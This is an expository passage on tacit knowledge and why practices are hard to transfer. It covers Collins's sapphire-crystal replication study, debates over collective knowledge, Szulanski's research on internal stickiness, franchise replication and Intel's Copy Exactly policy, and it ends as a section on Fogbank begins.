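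In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a piece of sapphire Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 ways of hanging it, but got no further than 2×10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists carried on because they had watched Checkhov work and trusted him. He came back with another piece in the summer of 1999, and in mid-June, after a week that included 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which counts against the idea that success depended on Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford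 with no Russian present.

The leader of the Glasgow team thought that the main thing they had learned from their visitor, Checkhov, was patience. When several runs in one morning gave the same Q, the team used to be tempted to accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, changing things by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. The team learned that the measurement stays difficult even after a first success.

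Checkhov also halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber, which had taken the Glasgow group about two and a half hours before every measurement. He accepted a poorer vacuum because it still let him learn most of what he needed, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement.

His threads were also very short. A thread has natural frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's, the thread drains energy from the crystal. Halving the length of a stretched string doubles the gaps between its frequencies, so a match is less likely. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those in a full-size detector, and they had to spend more time getting the length right.

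A book by Braginsky and two colleagues had already published some of this. It recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the drawing as a rough sketch, and nobody had words for the right amount of fat. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this and found that only some people had the right kind of skin, so they recorded in their notebook whose grease was on which thread.

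The visits were probably the main reason for Glasgow's success, but the evidence is inconclusive because Checkhov brought a different crystal the second time. An Australian group also briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire, so a visit was not the only way to succeed. Collins also suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, which would be easier than arranging a visit. A reader who knows that success took 165 runs (his invented example) will not give up after 20.

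### When there is no smoking wall

In both cases, everyone agreed on what would count as success. Collins also studied an earlier dispute over gravitational waves, in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them and others could not confirm it. Collins realized he could not tell who had a working detector, because that was what the physicists were arguing about. He calls this problem the experimenters' regress. People judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gave the right result, but they need a properly done experiment to know what the right result is.

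*Replication after Collins* (2025), a study of psychologists who repeat each other's experiments, finds that they too have to ask what should count as the same experiment and the same result. Offices may have a similar problem. An insurance company that copies its best claims department can soon see how many claims the new department settles, but a bad copy may look as good as the original until the company finds out how many fraudulent claims it paid, which may take years.

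### From five kinds to three

In the sapphire paper, Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can learn from another through personal contact but cannot, or cannot yet, learn from instructions.

| Kind | Why the instructions leave it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or a journal has no space for it | How good a vacuum to use in trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realize that the learner needs it, and the learner does not know to ask | The length of the thread |
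| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it, show it or let the learner feel it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without realizing that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit | The short lead on the laser |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how and can learn it only by unconscious imitation | Forming acceptable sentences in one's own language |

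The categories overlap. Collins says the vacuum and the length of the thread could each belong to either of the first two kinds, and that greasing has elements of the second, third and fourth. The lead comes from the laser study, but it fits the definition of unrecognized knowledge well. Collins found no sign that knowledge of the fifth kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared what he calls the language of science.

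Nine years later, Collins reduced the list to three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes untold for social or practical reasons, and includes secrets and cases of mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in people's bodies and brains, such as how to balance a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living there. Collins calls the three weak, medium and strong, respectively, according to how hard they are to make explicit.

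Relational knowledge can easily become explicit a bit at a time, when somebody reveals a secret or notices what the learner is missing. Nobody could state all of it at once, because there is no limit to the things a particular stranger might not know.

Collins thinks somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit too, but in a different sense. He counts a skill as explicit if science can explain it or someone can build a machine to perform it, even if the skilled person learns nothing from the explanation. Skilled typists, for example, slow down when they think about the keys. Collins regards this as a fact about human bodies, because a machine that scans a page and types it out does not have this problem. His definition of "explicit" is generous, as Thornton's objection to the robot cyclist showed, and making a skill explicit in this sense would not help a typist train a successor.

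Collins makes an exception for collective knowledge. In his view, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because a society sets that standard. Similarly, a martial artist could win a fight by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and nothing about the artist's muscles explains why. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, describes Collins's underlying view that society connects people's brains somewhat as a brain connects its neurons, and that individuals are parasites on the knowledge of the whole.

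Collins states this exception cautiously. He says that collective knowledge cannot become explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small steps from present science will not lead there. He allows that some genius may find a scientific explanation of the social tomorrow, so his case rests partly on what scientists do not yet understand. His claim is also about explaining collective knowledge, not about whether a newcomer can acquire it without an explanation, as children clearly do.

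### How much of the laser was relational?

Collins later admitted that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge had been relational, and that all his earlier writings had mixed the three kinds together. He thinks people had not separated them before because they feel the same to a learner. Whether the expert is hiding something, has forgotten to mention it or cannot put it into words, the learner has to spend time with the expert.

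Once physicists understood the lead, anyone could write "keep this wire short". The laser study is therefore good evidence that people fail to pass on what they could have told each other, but much weaker evidence that some things cannot be told. In 1974 Collins used it to illustrate the claim that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules, which may be impossible to formulate even in principle. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (2013), his colleague Trevor Pinch also asks what conclusions Collins's examples really support.

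Philosophers have disputed the definition and name of relational tacit knowledge. Nearly any knowledge can be tacit for one person and explicit for another, so the word "relational" means little unless the writer specifies for whom the knowledge is tacit, and when. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that relational tacit knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it because it shows how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit is. In a review of Collins's 2010 book, Charles Lowney gave learning a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational tacit knowledge.

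Collins replied to Lowney that a craft shouldn't be classified as one kind of tacit knowledge, because a single activity usually involves all three kinds. He wrote that relational knowledge is just knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason". He isn't puzzled that something can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another, because while it is tacit, people still have to acquire it the way they acquire any tacit knowledge.

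That seems a fair answer, but the category is still too broad to be much help to an organization trying to fix the problem. Someone keeping a secret needs a reason to share it. If the trouble is mismatched salience, a visit may be enough. If the short lead also counts as relational, neither willingness to share nor a visit would have led anyone to write it down, because somebody first had to find out by experiment that it mattered.

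### Does everyone have the same thing?

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, has a more basic objection. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) asks whether the practices, traditions and tacit pictures of the world that scholars describe as "shared" are real things or only figures of speech. He set out to contribute to the theory of tradition but ended up arguing that the idea, in its standard forms, should be given up. Turner (2013) restates the argument in *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, roughly as follows.

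1. If people share a piece of tacit knowledge, each of them must have the same thing.
2. Something must therefore have put the same thing into many different heads.
3. Nothing passes directly from one brain to another. A learner has only what other people say and do, and the objects they use.
4. People often misunderstand each other even when they speak plainly. To give everyone the same tacit knowledge, training would have to be far more accurate than speech, and it isn't.
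5. Training corrects what people do. It can make them perform alike, but it cannot show that they are alike inside.

Turner rejects the usual reply that people must share a framework because they could not otherwise communicate. He answers that communication shows at most that people need something besides explicit rules, not that they all have the same thing. He thinks individual habits, formed through each person's own experience, explain the facts just as well. Rituals such as prayer make people behave alike outwardly, though the effects on each person differ. Objects can also sustain a practice. American Indians who took up riding may have owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship, because they had the horses and could work out the skills for themselves.

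*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner, 2013) applies this to Collins and argues that he confuses the social with the collective. Collins's evidence shows that people learn by dealing with one another, which is social, but not that they all draw on one body of knowledge that belongs to the group. For example, a town's standard for good bread might come from bakers and customers continually correcting each other, even if no two of them have quite the same idea of a good loaf.

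Collins has discussed Turner's criticism in print since 2001. His reply to Lowney also suggests an answer to it, although Turner was not his target there. He describes knowledge as a "substance" that people pass around, and he compares the social to gravity as Newton understood it. Nobody could see or touch gravity, and it seemed to act mysteriously at a distance, but it had consequences. Collins likewise uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain it. He concedes that his account has a loose end, since he wants to study knowledge as stuff but also says that only humans can know anything.

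The comparison with gravity is only partly convincing, because Newton had a law that predicted how strongly two bodies would attract each other, and Collins has nothing like it for collective knowledge. Turner also doesn't deny that people coordinate, only that they need identical knowledge to do so. Collins himself has supplied an argument for this view. Turner (2014), in *Introduction*, credits him with the point that one thing can do the job of another without working the same way inside. Collins had machines in mind, but the same could be true of two bakers.

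The laboratory studies do not settle the matter, since on Collins's own account no knowledge of the fifth kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow. What happened there fits Turner's view well. One of the Glasgow physicists learned to judge by eye whether a thread had left enough grease on the crystal. His sense of "enough" may have differed from Checkhov's. But too much or too little grease lowered the Q, so both men could correct their judgment by measuring it, and that would have been enough to bring their results together.

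Turner still held this view in *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), a discussion of how practices last, where he denies that people have "cookie cutter brains" that have all downloaded the same program. Exact copies of an AI model come close to fitting that description, so the third step of his argument fails for them. That step still holds for the people whose work the model learned from, since the model has only what they said, did and made.

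## Why does the best way of working spread so slowly inside one firm?

Some of the physicists who failed to build a laser had learned from a rival who was keeping something back. Two branches of one company should have less to hide from each other. They have the same owner, no patent prevents one from copying the other, and head office can tell one branch to show the other how it works. If secrecy were the main obstacle to copying, good practice should spread quickly inside a firm.

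The best way of working often doesn't spread within a firm at all. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, the management researcher Gabriel Szulanski (1996) wrote that he frequently found one unit of a company performing twice as well as another, otherwise comparable unit, and that the gap could reach ten to one. Robert Camp, who compared the performance of units at Xerox, told him that gaps of 200 to 300 percent were typical. General Motors struggled to move manufacturing practices between its divisions, and IBM had only limited success with its redesigned logistics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Lewis Platt, a former head of Hewlett-Packard, reportedly said that the company could do dramatically better if it only knew what it knows.

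The two-to-one figure comes from a footnote and rests mainly on Szulanski and Camp's own observations. Part of such a gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, one claims office may be quicker than another because its customers file simpler claims. But gaps this large could easily reflect differences in knowledge as well.

### Measuring stickiness

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, coined the term "sticky information" because he thought technical information was often costly to pass on, although economists had long treated information as almost free to transfer. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same information can therefore be sticky for one recipient and not for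 another. For example, a fractal program written for mathematicians is little help to an artist who wants to make pictures with fractals.

Information can be sticky because it is tacit or because so much of it is needed. If nobody knows in advance which details matter, the recipient may need all of them. A physicist who spoke to Collins about copying a gravitational wave detector said that the result might depend on how the builder had glued on certain parts, and that the builder might forget to mention that the technician always put a copy of *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight. The recipient may also lack the necessary skills, or the owner may charge for access. Von Hippel counts this charge as stickiness too, because he wants to study the effects of stickiness whatever its cause.

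Transferring know-how can be expensive. The economist David Teece studied 26 international transfers of technology in the 1970s and measured the cost of passing on and absorbing the know-how, excluding machines, blueprints and technical specifications. This cost ranged from 2% to 59% of a project's total cost and averaged 19%. Von Hippel points out that both sides in such studies were cooperating fully, so secrecy does not explain the cost.

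When information is hard to move, people may take the problem to the information instead. Marcie Tyre and von Hippel followed engineers diagnosing 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The malfunctioning machines were in the factory, and the test equipment and specialists were in a laboratory two or three hours away by car. Work on a single problem moved between them about twice on average, and seven times in some cases. Sending everything to the laboratory at the start would have been harder, because the engineers learned what they needed only by working on the fault.

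Szulanski adopted the word "sticky" but doubted that cost was the best measure of stickiness. To work out the extra cost of a difficult transfer, a researcher has to know what the same transfer would have cost without the difficulty. Companies rarely have that figure, because their accounts of earlier transfers are not comparable and people forget or embellish what happened. Two problems can also cost the same even though one is much harder to deal with. A late delivery that a clerk sorts out may cost as much as a quarrel that a senior manager has to settle, but people will remember the quarrel as harder.

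He therefore preferred "eventfulness", the extent to which a transfer runs into problems that people remark on because their usual procedures can't deal with them. Eventfulness has a natural zero, since people have little to say about a transfer that went smoothly. But it measures surprise as well as difficulty. A company that expects a hard year and plans for it may report an uneventful transfer, while a company with a careless timetable may report a sticky one, even though its practice was easier to move.

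### Four stages of a transfer

Szulanski treats a transfer as an exchange between two particular units. He avoids the word "diffusion" because it suggests that a practice spreads gradually through a firm regardless of who receives it. The exchange has four stages. Suppose one branch of an insurance company catches far more fraud than the others.

1. **Initiation** lasts until the company decides to transfer the practice. Someone has to notice that the branch does better, find out how, and judge whether its method would suit a second branch. This is hard if the branches keep different statistics or if the successful one cannot explain its success.
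2. **Implementation** lasts from the decision to the first day of use. The branches exchange people and information, and often change the practice to suit the recipient. The second branch may be too busy to release anyone for training, or the first may turn out to understand its own method less well than everyone thought.
3. **Ramp-up** lasts from the first day of use until the results are satisfactory. Newly trained people leave, their replacements learn on the job, and the practice has side effects that nobody expected.
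4. **Integration** begins once the results are satisfactory, as the practice gradually becomes ordinary. Temporary workarounds may turn into habits, and the branch may start to question why it adopted the practice at all.

### Nine possible barriers

Szulanski drew on earlier research to list nine barriers that might make a transfer sticky. Two are features of the knowledge. One is causal ambiguity, which the laser builders faced when they copied a short wire without knowing why it had to be short. The other is that the practice is unproven, which gives a branch less reason to put up with the disruption of adopting it.

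Causal ambiguity came into the study of firms through *Uncertain Imitability*, in which the economists Lippman and Rumelt (1982) tried to explain why some firms stay more profitable than others even when none has market power or an advantage of size. In their model, a firm cannot know how efficient it will be before it enters an industry. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and half of all entrants end up with a business worth $16 million and half with nothing. Entrants can expect $8 million on average, which is less than the cost of entry, so nobody else enters. The successful firms keep their advantage, although everyone is free to try to copy them. Klein (2012), in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, notes that their paper, like Nelson and Winter's book of the same year, influenced research on business strategy much more than economics.

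Szulanski applied this reasoning within the firm. If rivals cannot work out what makes a company good, its own branches may not be able to either. After a failed attempt to copy the fraud team, the company might still not know whether a skill was missing or something about the second branch got in the way.

Two more barriers come from the source, the unit that already has the practice. It may lack motivation to share the practice because it fears losing a privileged position, resents getting no reward for a hard-won success, or doesn't want to spend the time. The recipient may also consider the source unreliable and so question its advice.

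Three barriers come from the recipient, and the first is again a lack of motivation. Managers call one form of this "not invented here", a reluctance to accept ideas from outside. It can lead to stalling, pretended acceptance or even hidden sabotage.

A recipient may also lack absorptive capacity, the term Cohen and Levinthal introduced in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) for a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, including basic skills, a shared language and experience from its own research and production. A branch that has never investigated a claim may not understand why the fraud team finds a certain receipt odd, even after a patient explanation. Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev similarly concluded from their work on research and agricultural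 productivity that little knowledge is borrowed where no local research takes place.

Retentive capacity is the recipient's ability to keep using what it has learned. A branch without it may use the first difficulties as an excuse to go back to its old ways.

The last two barriers come from the setting of the transfer. One is what Szulanski calls a barren context, such as a company where a unit loses status by admitting to a problem or where it is hard to justify a trip to another unit. The other is an arduous relationship between the source and the recipient, one that is distant and takes a lot of work. Passing on tacit knowledge can take many conversations, so it suffers if each of them is a struggle.

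### The survey

Szulanski looked for companies that were already trying hard to spread their best practices. More than 60 expressed interest, and eight took part in the main survey, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He asked them to choose transfers between units of the same standing, preferably ones that had shown signs of difficulty. He excluded practices that one person could carry out alone, because he wanted to study routines in Nelson and Winter's sense. The practices included software development procedures, technical drawing standards, and a system in which employees appraise their bosses.

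Szulanski studied 122 transfers of 38 practices within the companies. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the source, one to the recipient and one to a third party. He got back 110 from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties, for a total of 271. Most of the questions were statements about the transfer, answered on a five-point scale from an emphatic yes to an emphatic no. He used the answers to score each of the nine barriers and five measures of stickiness. One measure covered the outcome (delays, overspending and disappointed expectations), and the other four each covered the difficulties at one stage of the transfer.

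Nine barriers and five measures make 45 possible pairs, so Szulanski used a method called canonical correlation to summarize them. It adds up the barriers into one score and the measures of stickiness into another:

barrier score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₉x₉

stickiness score = b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + … + b₅y₅

The x's are the barriers, the y's are the measures of stickiness, and the a's and b's are weights. The method finds the weights that make the two scores rise and fall together as closely as possible. Szulanski first rescaled all the variables to have the same spread, so their weights can be compared. A large weight means a barrier contributes a lot to the score when the other barriers stay the same.

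The correlation between the two scores was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring this shows that the scores share about three quarters of their variation. The correlation is high partly because the method searches for the weights that maximize it in the sample. Szulanski also reports that the barriers account for a smaller share, about 55%, of the variation in the five measures of stickiness.

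| Barrier | One of the things the questionnaire asked | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Did the recipient have the skills to implement the practice? | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Do people know why a given action has a given result? | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | How easy is communication between the two units? | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | Did the recipient see a benefit in having its staff trained? | 0.18 |
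| Barren context | Is it easy to justify time spent visiting other units? | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | Was there solid proof that the practice helped? | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | Did the source have a hidden agenda? | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | Did the source see a benefit in training the recipient's staff? | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Does the recipient regularly retrain its staff in the practice? | −0.25 |

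(The text of the paper gives 0.54 for absorptive capacity, and its diagram gives 0.53.)

Szulanski concludes that barriers of knowledge (a lack of absorptive capacity, causal ambiguity and an arduous relationship between units) clearly outweigh barriers of motivation. Managers usually told him the opposite, blaming jealousy between divisions, turf protection and a lack of incentives. The strategy scholar Michael Porter had likewise argued that a unit has little incentive to share what it knows, especially if sharing takes up the time of its best people. Szulanski thought that companies which relied on incentives alone were treating the wrong problem. He suggested that they help units learn, bring them closer together, and try to understand their own practices before passing them on. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Szulanski later taught, counted more than 10,500 citations of his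 paper.

The negative weight for retentive capacity, which surprised Szulanski, means that recipients with better arrangements for keeping the practice going reported more trouble. He suggests that because all the recipients had been using the new practice for only four to eight months, their retentive capacity still reflected their hold on the old one, which they had to unlearn first. But the questions used to measure it were about retraining staff in the new practice and detecting faults in it. It seems at least as likely that the units with the most trouble had responded by retraining people and watching the results more closely.

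### How good is the evidence?

Many people left the questions about outcomes blank, so the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When Szulanski dropped the outcome measure, he could use 142. The correlation was then 0.84, and the same three barriers had the largest weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 142 questionnaires include the original 87, so this is not an independent test. Several of them may also describe the same transfer. Szulanski warns that the sample may be too small to estimate any but the three largest weights reliably, so the difference between 0.18 for the recipient's motivation and 0.05 for the source's is not a reliable finding.

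The numbers are also people's impressions after the fact. The same person rated both the barriers and the difficulties, and someone who remembered a bad transfer may have rated everything poorly. Asking three parties about each transfer guards against one side's bias but does not solve this problem, because each questionnaire entered the analysis separately.

Szulanski measured some causes of stickiness with questions much like the ones he used to measure stickiness itself. To measure stickiness during initiation, he asked whether the source could easily explain how it got its results. To measure causal ambiguity, he asked whether people knew why an action led to its result. A source that doesn't understand its practice will do badly on both, so the two measures are bound to be correlated. Similarly, he measured stickiness during implementation partly by whether the recipient knew what questions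 to ask, which is close to what absorptive capacity means. This overlap may make causal ambiguity and a lack of absorptive capacity look like stronger barriers than they are.

The survey cannot establish causes either, as Szulanski acknowledges. An arduous relationship may make a transfer difficult, but months of missed deadlines can also damage a good relationship.

### Was motivation really unimportant?

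Szulanski's study may have made motivation look less important than it is, because he chose companies that had strong incentives to transfer their best practices and regarded this as a priority. If nearly everyone in the sample was fairly willing, differences in willingness could not explain much, even if willingness matters a great deal elsewhere. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly predicts how many points they score, because nearly all of them are tall.

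He also had difficulty finding failed or abandoned transfers. A unit that flatly refuses to share its method can stop a transfer before it begins, so the transfer never appears in a survey. When the recipient lacks the necessary skills, it is more likely to struggle on, and the transfer is counted.

How Szulanski sorted the barriers also matters. He treats an arduous relationship as a knowledge barrier because knowledge passes through relationships. But only one of his three questions about it concerned communication. The other two were about whether the source and the recipient each sought collaboration, preferred to avoid it, or took part only if they had no choice, and those sound like questions about motivation. If the arduous relationship is a motivational barrier, motivation accounts for one of the three largest weights. Szulanski also used the source's reluctance to share crucial knowledge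 as one of his measures of stickiness, so he counted it as part of the difficulty to be explained.

Finally, motivation may affect transfer indirectly, through the other barriers. A branch that doesn't care about fraud will not have learned much about it, so it will have little absorptive capacity when the transfer begins. Each weight measures the effect of one barrier with the others held constant, so it leaves out such indirect effects.

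The companies in the study wanted to share their practices, and many of the transfers were difficult anyway. This is decent evidence that willing people often fail to pass on what they know, and so that incentives are not enough. It is much weaker evidence that willingness matters little.

Szulanski partly revised this conclusion in *The Process of Knowledge Transfer* (2000), which looked at each stage of the transfers separately. He expected factors affecting the opportunity for a transfer to matter most at the start, and factors affecting its execution to matter more later. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he found that motivation and the perceived reliability of the source were significant barriers in the first three stages. Absorptive capacity was the most important predictor of difficulty during implementation.

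He also found that a motivated recipient can make ramp-up harder. Eager people turn down outside help, take pride in making the practice their own, and change things they should have left alone. If motivation helps at one stage and hurts at another, a single weight for the whole transfer will hide some of its influence. This can't fully explain the low weight in 1996, however, because ramp-up contributed little to the overall stickiness score, with a weight of 0.07 compared with 0.44 for integration.

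Several of Szulanski's later papers seem to draw on the same survey, so they are new analyses more than independent checks. The 2000 paper again covers 122 transfers in eight firms. Jensen and Szulanski also used 122 transfers in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, and found that adapting a practice made it harder to move across a border. In *Overcoming stickiness*, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen asked whether a company should concentrate the methods best suited to passing on tacit knowledge in the initiation stage or save them for implementation. They argue that the better choice depends on how ambiguous the practice is and how arduous the relationship is. *Online Appendix 1* to that paper contains largely the same questions as in 1996, including the one about reluctance to share, which is used as a measure of stickiness.

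Evidence from other researchers is therefore more useful. Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles (2008), in *Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer*, were the first to try to pool the quantitative studies of knowledge transfer, and noted that its causes and consequences were still rather unclear. Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues (2012), in *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units*, focused on multinational companies. They found more than 600 studies and combined 31 data sets covering 10,432 cases in which one unit received new know-how from another.

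In this study, four factors together explained 30% of the differences in how far receiving units put the know-how to use. Frequent contact between people in the two units had a coefficient of 0.31, shared goals and values 0.31, trust 0.25, and absorptive capacity, the recipient's existing ability to understand new knowledge, 0.23. Like Szulanski's weights, these coefficients indicate the strength of each link when the other factors stay the same. The results support his view that absorptive capacity and relationships both matter, but not his ranking, because relationships look at least as important here as what the recipient already knows. The model did not include causal ambiguity.

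Montazemi and colleagues also planned to test pay as a motivator, but too few studies had measured it. The results they cite are mixed. In 2000, Anil Gupta and Vijay Govindarajan found no significant effect from tying the pay of a unit's general manager to the performance of a wider group of units. In 2008, Carl Fey and Patrick Furu found that tying such managers' pay to the results of the whole multinational increased knowledge sharing.

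The findings on receiving knowledge differ in a similar way. Gupta and Govindarajan found that general managers' pay had no significant effect on how much their units took in from others. Dana Minbaeva reported a positive effect in 2008, but in her study the incentive covered all of the receiving unit's employees. That difference makes sense if absorptive capacity matters as much as these studies suggest, because the employees who do the work have to learn the new practice. A bonus for the head of an insurance branch gives the claims staff no more reason to study how another branch detects fraud.

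## What is lost when a practice or a skilled worker moves to a new place?

Suppose one branch of an insurance company wants to learn how another catches fraud. Even if the successful branch is glad to teach it, they still have to decide what to copy. The successful branch has a checklist, and it also has a clerk who used to repair cars, an open office where people overhear each other's phone calls, and a town small enough for the staff to know every garage. Any of these could be why it does well. The company could instead send the successful branch's best adjuster to the other branch, but it may then discover that the adjuster had always relied on the clerk for advice about car damage.

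### Why a working example beats a manual

Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, wrote about firms that grow by opening one similar outlet after another, as fast-food chains do. They argue that much of the work is finding the formula to copy, though people tend to assume that such a firm only needs to repeat a simple one. The firm first creates and refines a business model, and only then stops changing it and copies it on a large scale.

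The Arrow core, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is what a firm would ideally copy. Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, describes it as the full and correct specification of the features that a firm can replicate and of the places where they would work best. In practice, the firm has to use a template, a working example that only approximates the core. Firms can easily forget about the places. If a café does well opposite a railway station, the owner may credit the coffee, until a second café sells the same coffee in a quiet suburb and fails.

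A manual covers only what its author thought to include. An author who has worked in one building for twenty years may not think to mention that the fraud team sees original receipts and not scans, because everyone there takes it for granted. People who have the original branch as a template can go and see what it does when a question comes up that the author didn't foresee.

The template is also useful when the copy fails. If the new branch follows the checklist and still misses most of the fraud, both branches can work through the same claims and look for the step where their results diverge. When their first attempt failed, the early laser builders similarly went back to a laboratory with a working laser.

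Szulanski and Jensen (2004) tested the value of templates by following transfers of marketing practices over eight years at Rank Xerox, Xerox's European subsidiary. As they had expected, using a template made transfers less sticky. They also found that it helped persuade people, which earlier theory had not mentioned. A sales manager who thinks a method could never work finds it harder to object when a colleague in another country is already making money with it.

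This makes the result harder to interpret. If a template works partly by persuading people, it is hard to say how much of its benefit comes from better motivation and how much from the details people could look up in it. Rank Xerox is also a single company, and a lot besides its use of templates must have changed in eight years.

### Changing a practice before it works

A company that takes a practice abroad will usually want to adapt it to local customers and habits. Jensen and Szulanski expected such changes to make transfers easier, but in their 2004 paper on moving practices across borders, they were surprised to find that the changes made transfers harder. The data seem to come from Szulanski's 1996 survey, but the question about adaptation is new and brings new problems in answering it.

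Jensen and Szulanski measured adaptation with seven questions. One is about how much the recipient's version of the practice differs from the source's, from "exactly the same" to "completely different". Others are about whether the recipient made unnecessary modifications, went against experts' advice, or had to make unforeseen changes because its environment turned out to be different. Anyone who answers yes to the latter questions is already describing a troubled transfer, so this measure is bound to be related to stickiness.

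Trouble with a transfer can also cause adaptation, since a branch that cannot get the checklist to work will start to change it. An easy transfer is not necessarily a good one. If the staff spend six extra months rewriting a practice to comply with Spanish law, the transfer is sticky, but the company is better off than if it had installed the old version smoothly and broken the law.

Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, studied when a franchise expanding abroad changed its practices. Presumptive adaptation means changing a practice before it works in the new place, on the assumption that people can get the new version right without consulting a working example. Szulanski and Jensen found that this slowed the growth of the franchise network, which grew much faster when the people running it stayed close to the original.

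Early changes make it harder to find out what went wrong. If a branch copies everything except the wording of the checklist and then misses fraud, it has one difference to investigate. If it has made ten changes, any one of them or any combination may be at fault, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities. Comparing the copy with the template then helps much less, because the branch already knows about the ten differences.

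The study was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment, so a better market or more experienced managers may account for some of the faster growth. Some changes also can't wait, such as using the forms that local law requires of a foreign branch from the first day. The sensible approach is to make the unavoidable changes, get the copy working, and then try improvements a few at a time.

### Franchise outlets that depart from the standard

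Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, in *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), tested whether franchise outlets that depart from the template close more often, using data that followed a large number of outlets over time. Lapses in following the required routines substantially raised an outlet's chance of failure, according to *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a later study of franchising. This contradicts managers' long-held belief that a chain should adapt to each new environment.

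Selection could explain part of this result. An owner who is losing money may cut back on training or stop stocking slow-selling items, in which case the losses lead the owner to break the chain's rules. Owners who ignore the rules may also be worse at running a shop in general.

An outlet may benefit from following a chain's rules even if the rules are arbitrary. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* points out that an outlet that departs from the standard no longer fits the chain's logistics and support systems, and customers may not regard it as a proper member of the chain. In that case, the survival of outlets that follow the rules shows that matching the rest of the chain is useful, but not that the original rules were especially good.

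The same study found that making new copies can harm the existing ones. It used ten years of monthly data on thousands of American outlets of a very large non-food chain. The chain's area offices were responsible for opening outlets and for checking that existing ones followed the routines. In areas where new outlets opened faster, existing ones followed the routines less closely.

The proposed explanation is that managers have limited attention. A district manager at Hardee's, a burger chain, estimated that opening one restaurant had taken more than half her time for several weeks, while she was still responsible for several others. The effect was weaker where an area office had already dealt with outlets that failed to follow the routines. Fast-growing areas may also differ in other ways, such as how quickly staff leave. Still, a chain that expands quickly should probably check whether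 its template is still in good order.

### Copy Exactly

The chip maker Intel turned this kind of caution into a rule. Intel develops a new manufacturing process in one factory and then moves it to high-volume factories. Engineers at the receiving factories used to make improvements as they installed the process, and those factories often took a long time to match the original's yield, the share of chips that work. In 1998, Intel's C. J. McDonald described the policy that replaced this practice, called Copy Exactly, in the company's technical journal. A receiving factory must copy everything that might affect the process, unless this is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.

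The rule applies to anything that *might* matter, so an engineer who wants to change a detail has to justify the change, even if no one has proved that the detail is important. This is a reasonable way to deal with causal ambiguity, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small change in one can ruin the result of another much later.

Intel also checks whether it has copied enough. Engineers compare the two factories' inputs, such as the purity of gases and water, then what each machine does, then measurements on partly finished chips, and finally the finished product. If the inputs match but the chips don't, the engineers know they have missed something and roughly where to look. Once the factories match, the engineers introduce improvements in both at the same time to keep them alike.

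McDonald reports that new factories matched the original's yield much sooner under this rule. This is Intel's own comparison of earlier and later transfers, and its equipment and experience also improved in those years. Copying everything is expensive, and some of the details will be useless, like the precise machining that one laboratory demanded for its laser's electrodes. It is also easier for a chip factory, which can filter its air and water, than for most workplaces. An insurance company, for example, can't give a new branch the old branch's customers.

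### Fogbank

Copy Exactly requires an original that is still running, or at least very good records of it. The US government had neither when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced Fogbank from 1975 to 1989. The government needed more when it later decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines.

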